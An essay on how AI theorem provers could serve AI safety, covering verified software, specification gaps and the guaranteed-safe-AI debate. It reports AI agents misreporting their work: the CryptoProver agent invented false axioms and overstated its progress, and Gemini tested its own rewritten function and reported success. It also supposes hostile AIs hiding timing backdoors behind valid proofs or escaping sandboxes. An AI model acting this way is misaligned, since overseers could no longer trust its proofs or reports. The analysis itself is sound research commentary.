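This is a modest record for a year in which AI systems settled the Riemann Hypothesis, but hardly anyone had tried the strongest provers on safety questions. Levine's public collection of such questions opened only in September, and AI had helped to write it. Claude Fable 5 produced roughly 200 pages of open problems in a single night, and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. Thinking up theorems, which Bob considered most of the work, is evidently getting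 easier, but recognising the ones that matter may not be. Bob's worry about letting a hostile AI suggest the theorems would also apply to letting it judge which ones matter.

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread, one commenter thought that many problems in agent foundations were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". A superhuman prover could make some of the hard ones tractable. It would help less with the ill-defined ones, such as how an agent should reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, because someone first has to decide what properties a good answer should have.

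The objection has held up well against the idea that one decisive theorem would make AI safe. Since 2021 provers have gone from struggling with school contests to solving Millennium Prize Problems, but nobody has named a statement whose proof would solve alignment. The objection is much weaker against the idea that theorems could help steadily, because compact proofs, ARC's estimates and Levine's list all supply precise open questions. All three depend on a formal definition of success or failure, which is their main limit. Such a definition exists for a program that picks the largest number and for the coin game, but not for a chat assistant. Ordinary software falls in between, since engineers can often write down at least part of what a program must do.

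## How much safety does formally verified software buy?

To verify a program, engineers write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years to test them all.

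Verifying software is the most practical use anyone has proposed for AI provers, because the questions already exist. For every program in use, people would like to know whether some input can crash it or let an attacker in. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629. Criminals can exploit flaws like these, and a misaligned AI could use them to escape the computers it runs on. Verification could remove many such flaws before anyone finds them. It could also let people run code from an AI they don't trust, because they would be relying on the proof.

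### A sorting function that doesn't sort

Tony Hoare set out the basic method in 1969. In the notation that is now usual, {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. A simple case is

$$\{x \ge 0\}\quad x := x + 1\quad \{x \ge 1\}.$$

The proof replaces x with x + 1 in the final condition, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1, and this follows from x ≥ 0. Loops are harder because the number of passes can vary. Their proofs need an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each pass. For a loop that adds up a list, one invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Much of the ingenuity in verifying a program goes into finding invariants.

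Choosing the specification takes a different kind of care. Suppose an engineer asks an untrusted AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. The engineer specifies that the output must be in order, and the AI sends back a function called `cheat`:

```lean
def OutputSorted (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def cheat (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

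theorem cheat_passes : OutputSorted cheat :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The specification requires each number in the output to be less than or equal to every later one. `cheat` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has nothing out of order, so Lean accepts the proof.

Requiring an output of the same length wouldn't fix this, because a function could return a list of zeros. Requiring the same set of values wouldn't either, because a function could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2]. The missing condition is that the output rearranges the input:

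```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`cheat` fails this test on every list except the empty one. A list of numbers has only one sorted arrangement, so the new specification leaves the AI no choice about the output.

A specification that only requires the output to be the sorted list still lets the AI choose how to compute it. A function that tries every arrangement until it finds the right one meets the specification, but at a billion arrangements per second, it could take 77 years to sort 20 numbers. Another function might use all the computer's memory. Running time can also reveal information about a secret list. Insertion sort, a common method, needs 999 comparisons for 1,000 numbers that are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse, so someone who times it learns something about the list's original order.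 A Lean function of this type can only return a value, but a C function could also send a copy of the list over the internet unless the specification rules that out.

### The record before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program can use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof runs to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C. It took around 20 person-years, including work on tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly.

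A verified kernel can protect a system far larger than itself by confining unverified programs. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers installed the verified kernel seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel. The attackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs by feeding random programs to C compilers. Every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They also tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and the errors they found were in parts that the proof did not cover.

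Verified systems that use networks and disks have done less well. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers. Reviewing and testing the code turned up 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified code and unverified code such as the operating system that sends network packets. Others were in the specifications or in the use of the verifier, according to the MIT course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems*.

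One question in the notes is whether a specification requires a server to carry out each request at most once. Without that requirement, a bank's server could meet its specification and still make the same payment twice if the network delivered a request twice. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) adds that none of the 16 bugs was in the original protocols these systems implement.

### What the half-day "Signal" proof covered

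The record before AI suggests that formal verification works very well on the parts of a system it covers, but that few projects could afford it. The most striking claim about its cost with AI is that a tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for under $500, work that had taken three specialists five months. Inc. Russia repeated this claim in its coverage of the start-up &Truth.

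The paper behind the claim, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* by Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), verifies curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses for arithmetic on elliptic curves, which are standard in encryption. It does not verify Signal's protocol, the rules by which phones agree on keys and exchange messages. The Beneficial AI Foundation has a separate project to verify that protocol and its code, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*.

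The paper's system, CryptoProver, uses Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. A developer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before it runs and what must be true when it finishes. Verus then uses an automated solver to check that the code meets the contract. Users have to trust that solver, which is much larger than Lean's kernel.

People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, the definitions those contracts used, a set of trusted facts including 48 axioms, and the order in which to verify the modules. Claude Fable 5 then wrote all the intermediate statements and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in recorded fees. Sun and colleagues say the 11.4 hours and the five months are not directly comparable, because the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent supplying these inputs, and the five months are calendar time, not hours worked.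 They still expect a large saving in human effort.

An early version of CryptoProver misreported its success. The agent's instructions prohibited new axioms, but nothing enforced this. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit found 11 proofs that depended on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false. One of these axioms implied that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken neighbouring modules. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so the task had not been too hard for it.

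Sun and colleagues replaced the instructions with automatic checks that reject any work that adds an axiom, changes the specification being proved or breaks another module. A run of the same model without these checks or the rest of CryptoProver cost $1,117, and the model reported that it had finished when seven errors remained. The paper acknowledges that the checks can block only the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of.

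The proof also doesn't cover timing, which matters a great deal in cryptography. Suppose a function compares a password with the stored one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. It meets the specification "return true exactly when the two are equal", but it takes slightly longer for each correct letter at the start. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses to find an eight-letter password, whereas blind guessing could take 209 billion. A programmer might make this mistake by accident, but an AI that wanted to leave itself a way in could make it deliberately and attach a valid proof.

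*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives a broader estimate of the saving. It describes AI agents writing and verifying security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification, and estimates that this cut costs by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The same reduction would cut seL4's 20 person-years to between 6 and 12 person-months, but nobody has shown that the ratio holds for kernels.

In one case an agent swapped two fields in the key calculation for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. Every proof passed and the opening handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed in an ordinary test against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The specification evidently didn't rule out the swap.

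Making proofs easier to produce should also make it easier to keep verified software up to date, since a change to the code can invalidate its proof. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has to be conservative about updating a cryptographic library it verified because the checks take so long. AI could redo the proofs after each change, although Sun and colleagues say it is still an open question whether machine-written proofs are easy to maintain.

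### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Some requirements apply to almost every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work that uses such requirements. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test already has a starting point in the code and an obvious requirement that nothing should crash.

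Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it then proved, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, that the program exits normally with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has around 600,000 lines, three times as many as the whole seL4 proof of 2009.

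RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Random testing is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, but the program can't be proved safe while the bug remains. Claude fixed bugs it found and proved the corrected programs safe.

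These proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being right. They also avoid a problem that Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes, where programmers make mistakes when turning a verified design into code. But the guarantees cover only inputs under 64 MB and programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers have other processors, which run different compiled code, so they would need new proofs.

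The property is also weak. `cheat` would satisfy it, because a function that always returns the empty list never crashes. But many attacks depend on memory errors, in which a program writes outside the space set aside for its data and lets an attacker take control. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Developers can avoid most of these errors without proofs by writing in Rust. For the large amount of existing C code, though, proving a program safe may now be easier than rewriting it.

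### Benchmarks and company claims

Benchmarks for verified code usually give the model a specification and ask for a program and a proof, so they measure proving more than specifying. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and tested models on them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many small steps to an automated solver, which probably explains part of the difference. These scores are a year old, so they are a weak guide to what current models can do.

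Most of those tasks were also small. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) introduces Dalek Bench, a more realistic Lean benchmark based on the elliptic-curve library that CryptoProver verified. A model has to work with a real project's definitions, names and proof conventions. The benchmark leaves out some of the library's code because the tool that translates Rust into Lean could not handle it reliably.

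Companies raised large sums for this work in autumn 2026. &Truth launched publicly on 29 October with $70 million in seed funding. It is building on Lean and plans to make its basic libraries open source, according to Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*. Chuyue Sun and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote CryptoProver, work there, Barrett as co-chief executive. Sebastian Ullrich (2026) announced that he had joined as Chief Lean Officer while keeping his role at the organisation that develops Lean. The team is well qualified, but the company has yet to achieve its aim of checking code in any programming language.

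Two days earlier Harmonic said that its prover Aristotle could now verify software in C and chip designs in Verilog. In *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, Soni also reports a claim by DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, that Aristotle recreated some of its reactor control software in four hours from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. That would be impressively fast, but a prompt that short leaves much of what counts as correct up to Aristotle.

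The London start-up Sequent raised $2.2 million in November for Alan, a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Cade Metz of The New York Times lists Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI among those hoping to verify the world's software with Lean. He also notes that code is much messier to train on than mathematics, and that somebody has to write the specification before an AI can prove anything.

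### When AI writes the specification too

AI can also write specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes them for C programs and tries to verify the programs against them, using about 99 calls to a language model and 62 cents in fees. The paper contrasts this with a real project in which people spent five months writing specifications and completing the verification of a program that reads the certificates used by secure websites.

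According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who automate specifications with AI may get a false sense of security. In the sorting example, an AI that writes both the specification and the program could specify only that the output is in order, write a program that always returns the empty list, and report a complete proof.

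CryptoProver offers a partial answer. The AI wrote many internal specifications, but people wrote the contracts for the public functions, and the AI could not change them. For example, if the contract for a sorting function requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and the AI proves only that its helper function returns an ordered list, that result is too weak to prove the contract. An AI can therefore write internal specifications without weakening the final guarantee, as long as people write the outermost ones or check them carefully. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) divides the work in the same way, with the verifier checking the proof and people checking that the specification is the right one to prove.

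People make mistakes in outermost specifications too, as the at-most-once example suggests. Developers can test a specification by checking it against programs they know are wrong. `OutputSorted` should reject a function that always returns the empty list, but it accepts it, which reveals the missing condition. *VerusEval* (2026) benchmarks the specifications that language models write for Verus, and tests more than whether the verifier accepts them.

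Some software is impossible to specify fully. An article in The Indian Express quotes Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University: "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". The article mentions social media services, which must handle millions of unpredictable users. Engineers can still specify some requirements for these services, such as that only the owner of an account can read its private messages.

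### Why testers still find bugs

Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, is sceptical of formal verification because his company spent millions of dollars on it, then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests, according to Inc. Russia. Antithesis (2026) sells automated testing, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. His experience is nevertheless consistent with the findings of Fonseca and colleagues and with the swapped SSH fields.

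Tests can also help where a proof and a running program may differ. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a slow checker for those proofs, written in Lean with a theorem about what it accepts, and a fast C++ checker for everyday use. The two checkers agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people have to compare them by hand.

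Max von Hippel's essay *Formal Methods are not Slopless* lists ways a proof can mislead its reader. He and his co-authors once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked it to test the function. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested its own version and reported that the test had passed. An AI could similarly verify a simplified program and leave the bugs in the original. A proof can also be trivial by accident. For example, a proof that assumes the program finishes establishes nothing about a program that runs forever.

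The essay also discusses errors in the proof assistants themselves. Users of Agda, one such assistant, had reported 83 ways to prove a false statement, nine of which were still unresolved. Since anything can be proved from a false statement, an AI under pressure to produce proofs has a reason to look for more such errors. Several commenters thought this problem was fixable. One knew of no holes in Lean's kernel and later pointed to Comparator, the Lean project's tool for checking untrusted proofs.

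Another commenter suggested writing software in Lean from the start, which would avoid translation errors and leave only Lean's compiler to trust. The answer was that most people who program with AI will probably stay with Python and TypeScript, because models are best at those languages and beginners can read them. The zlib rewrite shows that AI can sometimes do the translation, but someone must then persuade users to adopt the new version.

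Von Hippel works on verified software despite all this. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he writes that it solves only some of the safety problems AI poses, but that he knows of no better solution to those. The objections in his essay concern how people should use proofs, and people can address most of them by checking the specification, testing the running program and using a hardened checker.

### Attacks that a proof doesn't stop

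How far these remedies help depends on how an attacker gets in.

| Attack | Effect of verifying the software |
|---|---|
| An oversized input overwrites memory | Stops it, if the proof covers memory safety in the code that runs |
| A crafted request gets round a permission check | Stops it, if the specification includes who may do what |
| An attacker takes over an unverified program on the same computer | A verified kernel can keep the damage inside that program |
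| An attacker learns a secret from the program's timing | Stops it only if the specification covers timing |
| An attacker makes the hardware misbehave | No protection, unless the proof allows for that fault |
| An attacker logs in with a stolen password | No protection, because the program is right to accept the password |
| An attacker persuades an authorised user to send money or data | No protection, because the program is right to obey the user |

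RowHammer is a hardware attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row that the program has no permission to touch. A proof about software usually assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it, so the proof remains valid even when the attack succeeds. Engineers can include such faults in their model of the hardware, but the specification then becomes longer and harder to check, and it covers only known faults.

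Attacks that use stolen passwords or deceived users are harder to deal with, because the software is doing what its specification requires. Engineers can specify that large payments need approval from two people and prove that the software applies this rule to every request. An attacker then has to deceive two people instead of one.

Verification adds the most safety in small programs that many others depend on, such as kernels, cryptographic libraries and the software that confines an untrusted AI. Their specifications change slowly and are short enough for people to check, and one proof protects everyone who uses the program. An AI inside a well-verified sandbox would struggle to escape through a software bug, but it could still look for a hardware fault or persuade an operator to let it out.

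## How much of the world outside mathematics and code can be stated formally?

The attacks that get past verified software exploit faulty hardware or people. Some researchers think proofs could eventually cover these too, along with whatever else an AI system does in the physical world. Their proposals are called guaranteed safe AI. If they work, a superhuman prover could certify a drone's flight plan or the output of a machine that makes DNA, and would be useful far beyond mathematics and code.

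### Machines that act only on a proof

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the boldest version of the claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They start from the point that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They propose that every device contain secure hardware that acts on a request only after checking a proof that the request satisfies a formal rule, or "provable contract". A drone would take off only with a proof that the flight was safe, and an AI chip would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance. Higher-level contracts would limit how anyone could change these rules, for example by requiring a vote.

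One of the proposal's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and sends out drones to spread it. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat every check.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs on such hardware to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. An AI would learn how to do a task, and a tool would turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. Researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Most of the tasks for which people use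 neural networks are harder to specify than addition.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives these proposals a common framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification, written in the model's terms, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier takes both, together with the AI system or one of its outputs, and produces a certificate that the specification holds in the model.

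A controller for a reservoir shows how the parts fit together. Let x be the distance of the water level from its target, in centimetres. Every minute the controller removes a tenth of that distance, while rain and demand move the level by some amount w, at most half a centimetre either way. In Lean, the guarantee is:

```lean
theorem level_safe (x w : ℕ → ℝ) (start : |x 0| ≤ 5)
    (rain : ∀ t, |w t| ≤ 1 / 2)
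    (step : ∀ t, x (t + 1) = 9 / 10 * x t + w t) :
    ∀ t, |x t| ≤ 5 := by
  intro t
  induction t with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [step k, abs_le]
    have h1 := abs_le.mp ih
    have h2 := abs_le.mp (rain k)
    constructor <;> linarith [h1.1, h1.2, h2.1, h2.2]
```

The assumptions `start`, `rain` and `step` are the world model. The last line of the statement, that the level always stays within 5 cm of its target, is the specification. The proof is the certificate, and it works like a loop invariant. If the level is within 5 cm now, the controller brings it within 4.5 cm and the rain adds at most 0.5 cm, so it is still within 5 cm a minute later.

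But the kernel can't check whether rain ever raises the level by more than half a centimetre a minute. If a storm adds 2 cm in one minute, the level could reach 6.5 cm above target, and the theorem would still be valid.

The model gives only a range for the rain, without probabilities, and the proof has to cover every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. A model for a self-driving car needn't predict what a pedestrian will do if the proof covers everything the pedestrian might do. This makes the proof more trustworthy but the car less useful. At 50 km/h a car needs about 14 metres to brake even if it reacts instantly, and a pedestrian at the kerb could step out at any moment, so the car would have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

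When chance matters, the guarantee is a bound on probability. For an AI system π and a set 𝓜 of models that people consider possible, the verifier establishes that

$$\Pr_M[\text{harm} \mid \pi] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

### What the bound is worth when the model may be wrong

Suppose the verifier proves that ε is one in a million, and there is a probability δ of 1% that the models all omit something decisive. In that case the proof gives no protection, so a bound on the real risk has to assume the worst:

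$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \le (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon + \delta = 0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \approx 1\%.$$

The true risk may be much lower, since a faulty model doesn't make harm certain, but the proof can't justify a lower figure. A prover that made ε a thousand times smaller would reduce the bound only from 1.0001% to 1.0000001%. Halving δ would nearly halve the bound, but δ depends on how well people understand the world.

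Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that acts in n steps and whose model has at most a δ chance of being wrong at each step. A plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is 0.1% and there are 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Partly for this reason, they suggest running a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

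They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events, and a simple backup controller. If the reservoir rose by 2 cm in a minute, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong, and the backup could open a spillway. This works when an error is visible early enough to correct.

The 1% figure also depends on how plans are chosen. If engineers test a model on 1,000 ordinary plans and it wrongly approves ten, a plan picked at random from that set has a 1% chance of being wrongly approved. An AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted result may pick a wrongly approved plan much more often, because a plan can look excellent when the model leaves out its flaws. A hostile AI would pick such a plan deliberately. As AIs become more capable, a model's error rate on ordinary plans becomes a less reliable guide to its error rate on the plans they propose.

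### Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the rover's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proofs did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

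A physical model also needs measurements, and no proof can establish that a measurement is right. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof about a machine applies to the machine in front of them. Someone could have altered the wiring or added a backdoor. A user of an online chatbot can check even less, because the company could provide a valid proof about one system while running another.

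In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, describes the problem as a series of gaps between properties, specifications, implementations and reality. For train doors, the property people want is that nobody falls out of a moving train. The specification might be that the doors stay locked whenever the speed sensor reads above zero, and the implementation is the code that does this. In reality, a wheel can lock and slide along an icy rail, so a sensor on that wheel reads zero while the train is moving. A proof usually closes only the gap between specification and implementation.

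He thinks neural networks are far too large for such proofs anyway, and that simplifying their arithmetic would make the results irrelevant. In the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216, so a theorem about exact numbers may not hold for the network when it runs. He argues that world models only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers work out directly what could go wrong.

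Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when the model is short, because a hydrologist, for example, can read the assumption about rain and object if it's wrong. The advantage shrinks if an AI has written a model with a million assumptions, since few people will read them.

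They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this shows only that the AI might have such a model, not that people could understand or check it.

### What the defenders would prove instead

In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of the individual points but thought engineers could avoid many of the problems by designing systems to be verifiable from the start. He also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. A critic replied that nobody can derive everyday behaviour from those laws without experiments, and doubted that an expert who knew only the laws could predict how water freezes under pressure. Both may be right about physics, but only the critic's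 point matters for verification, because a proof needs the steps that connect the laws to the behaviour.

Omohundro's main aim in the discussion was narrower than the 2023 paper suggests. He wanted to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, with proofs that an attacker of a specified kind can't, for example, obtain a secret key. One commenter explained why this is much easier than proving an AI harmless. Engineers can use a model of their own program to prove that it resists every possible input. To prove that an AI that can act anywhere won't harm anyone else, they would need a model of every system it might affect, including an old database on the internet with a bug that nobody has found.

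Protecting infrastructure may not stop an AI that avoids using it. Another commenter imagined a hostile AI building its own equipment in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

Hardware that checks proofs would partly address Dickson's question about identity. A device could hold a secret key and erase it if anyone opened the case, so a valid signature would be evidence that the device was intact. But this relies on the key always being erased when the case is opened, which is itself a claim about a physical object.

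Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simple kinds of self-verification are NP-complete, like 3-SAT. This seems a less serious obstacle than the gap between models and reality, since SAT solvers can already handle many large problems of this kind.

### A divider, an insulin pump, a drug and a speech

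How serious these objections are depends on the problem, because some need very little knowledge of the world.

Chip design formalizes well. For a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another, engineers have to write down the circuit, the number format and the rounding rule. People invented all three, and exact definitions already exist. The output must equal the exact quotient, correctly rounded. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip was found to divide some numbers wrongly because a table was missing a few entries, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. By 2023, a computer could run a proof for such a divider in 7.5 hours. The proof doesn't cover manufacturing defects or radiation, and engineers still test whole chips with random inputs. Cryptographic protocols formalize about as well, although their security proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is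 hard to solve.

Medical devices formalize partly. Engineers can specify exactly how much insulin a pump may deliver in an hour. To prove that the patient's blood sugar stays above a safe minimum, say 70 milligrams per decilitre, they must also write down how the body responds and how far the sensor can be wrong. Suppose the sensor reads 180 but may be 20 too high, and one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 30 and 60. Ignoring food and earlier doses, the largest dose that is safe in every case is

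$$\frac{160-70}{60} = 1.5 \text{ units}.$$

The cautious dose may be too small for a patient who responds weakly, whose blood sugar would fall by only 45. And if exercise has made the patient more sensitive than the model allows, so that each unit lowers blood sugar by 80, the supposedly safe dose could take it from 160 to a dangerous 40. A monitor could detect the rapid fall and stop the pump, but it couldn't remove the insulin already in the body. Similarly, engineers know the equations for a power grid's generators and cables, but they have to assume limits on demand, weather and equipment failures.

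The safety of a new drug in the human body can hardly be stated formally. Someone would have to write down how the molecule interacts with thousands of proteins, how people differ, what else they are taking, and how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

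Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with drug approval, but regulators mostly rely on trials, which can give a quantitative safety bound without a model of the body. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar people would have it.

The broad form of the proposal for DNA synthesis machines has the same problem. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving arbitrary DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for something narrower, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, because software can compare a sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and engineers can prove the comparison correct. But the comparison wouldn't catch a dangerous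 sequence that isn't on the list.

Persuasion is at least as hard to formalize as drug safety. To prove that a chatbot's reply won't mislead anyone, researchers would need a model of how each possible reader would react and whom they would tell. They would also have to define "misleading", and Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Developers could prove a much weaker claim, for example that every conversation begins with a notice that the user is talking to an AI.

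In political decisions, people also disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose one policy gives everyone £300 a year, and another gives the poorest fifth £1,000 and everyone else nothing. The first is worth £300 per person on average and the second £200. If a pound for the poorest fifth counts double, the first is worth £360 and the second £400. A proof assistant can check both calculations, but voters have to decide how much a pound for the poorest fifth should count. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would give. The highest level completely encodes everything people might want in every situation. Nobody knows how to write such a specification, for much the same reason that nobody can state alignment as a theorem.

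### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has come to focus on software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by David Dalrymple. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple predicted that people would eventually build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". He accepted that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, and planned to use AI to produce solutions that people could verify.

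The programme began in 2024 with three parts: mathematical tools, an £18 million grant to develop AI that would use them, and applications in the physical world. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors. The programme aimed to persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs.

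In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the abilities he had planned to pay for. He now favoured a verified firewall as a first demonstration. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that the most dangerous AI might stay out of general use, and cybersecurity had become more urgent.

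Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. By early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. The funding call requires teams to work in eight-week cycles and let an outside group attack what they build.

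The published results for the physical world are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now developing tools with industrial partners. This work is useful, but it is a long way from producing an AI that runs a supply chain with a proven limit on the risk of shortages.

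Ammann still hopes formal verification can reach energy grids, medical devices and scientific models, but for some scientific models she suggests verifying consistency instead of correctness. In a simple model of an epidemic, everyone is healthy, infected or recovered. A proof can show that the three groups always add up to the whole population, which would catch a programming error, but it can't show that the infection rate is right.

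ARIA's change of course is some evidence for Dickson's side of his 2024 exchange with Omohundro. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. Proving became much easier, and the programme then moved towards software, where the models already exist. But ARIA also had other reasons, including the growing threat of cyberattacks, so the move doesn't show that physical applications are impossible.

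### How much of the value is within reach?

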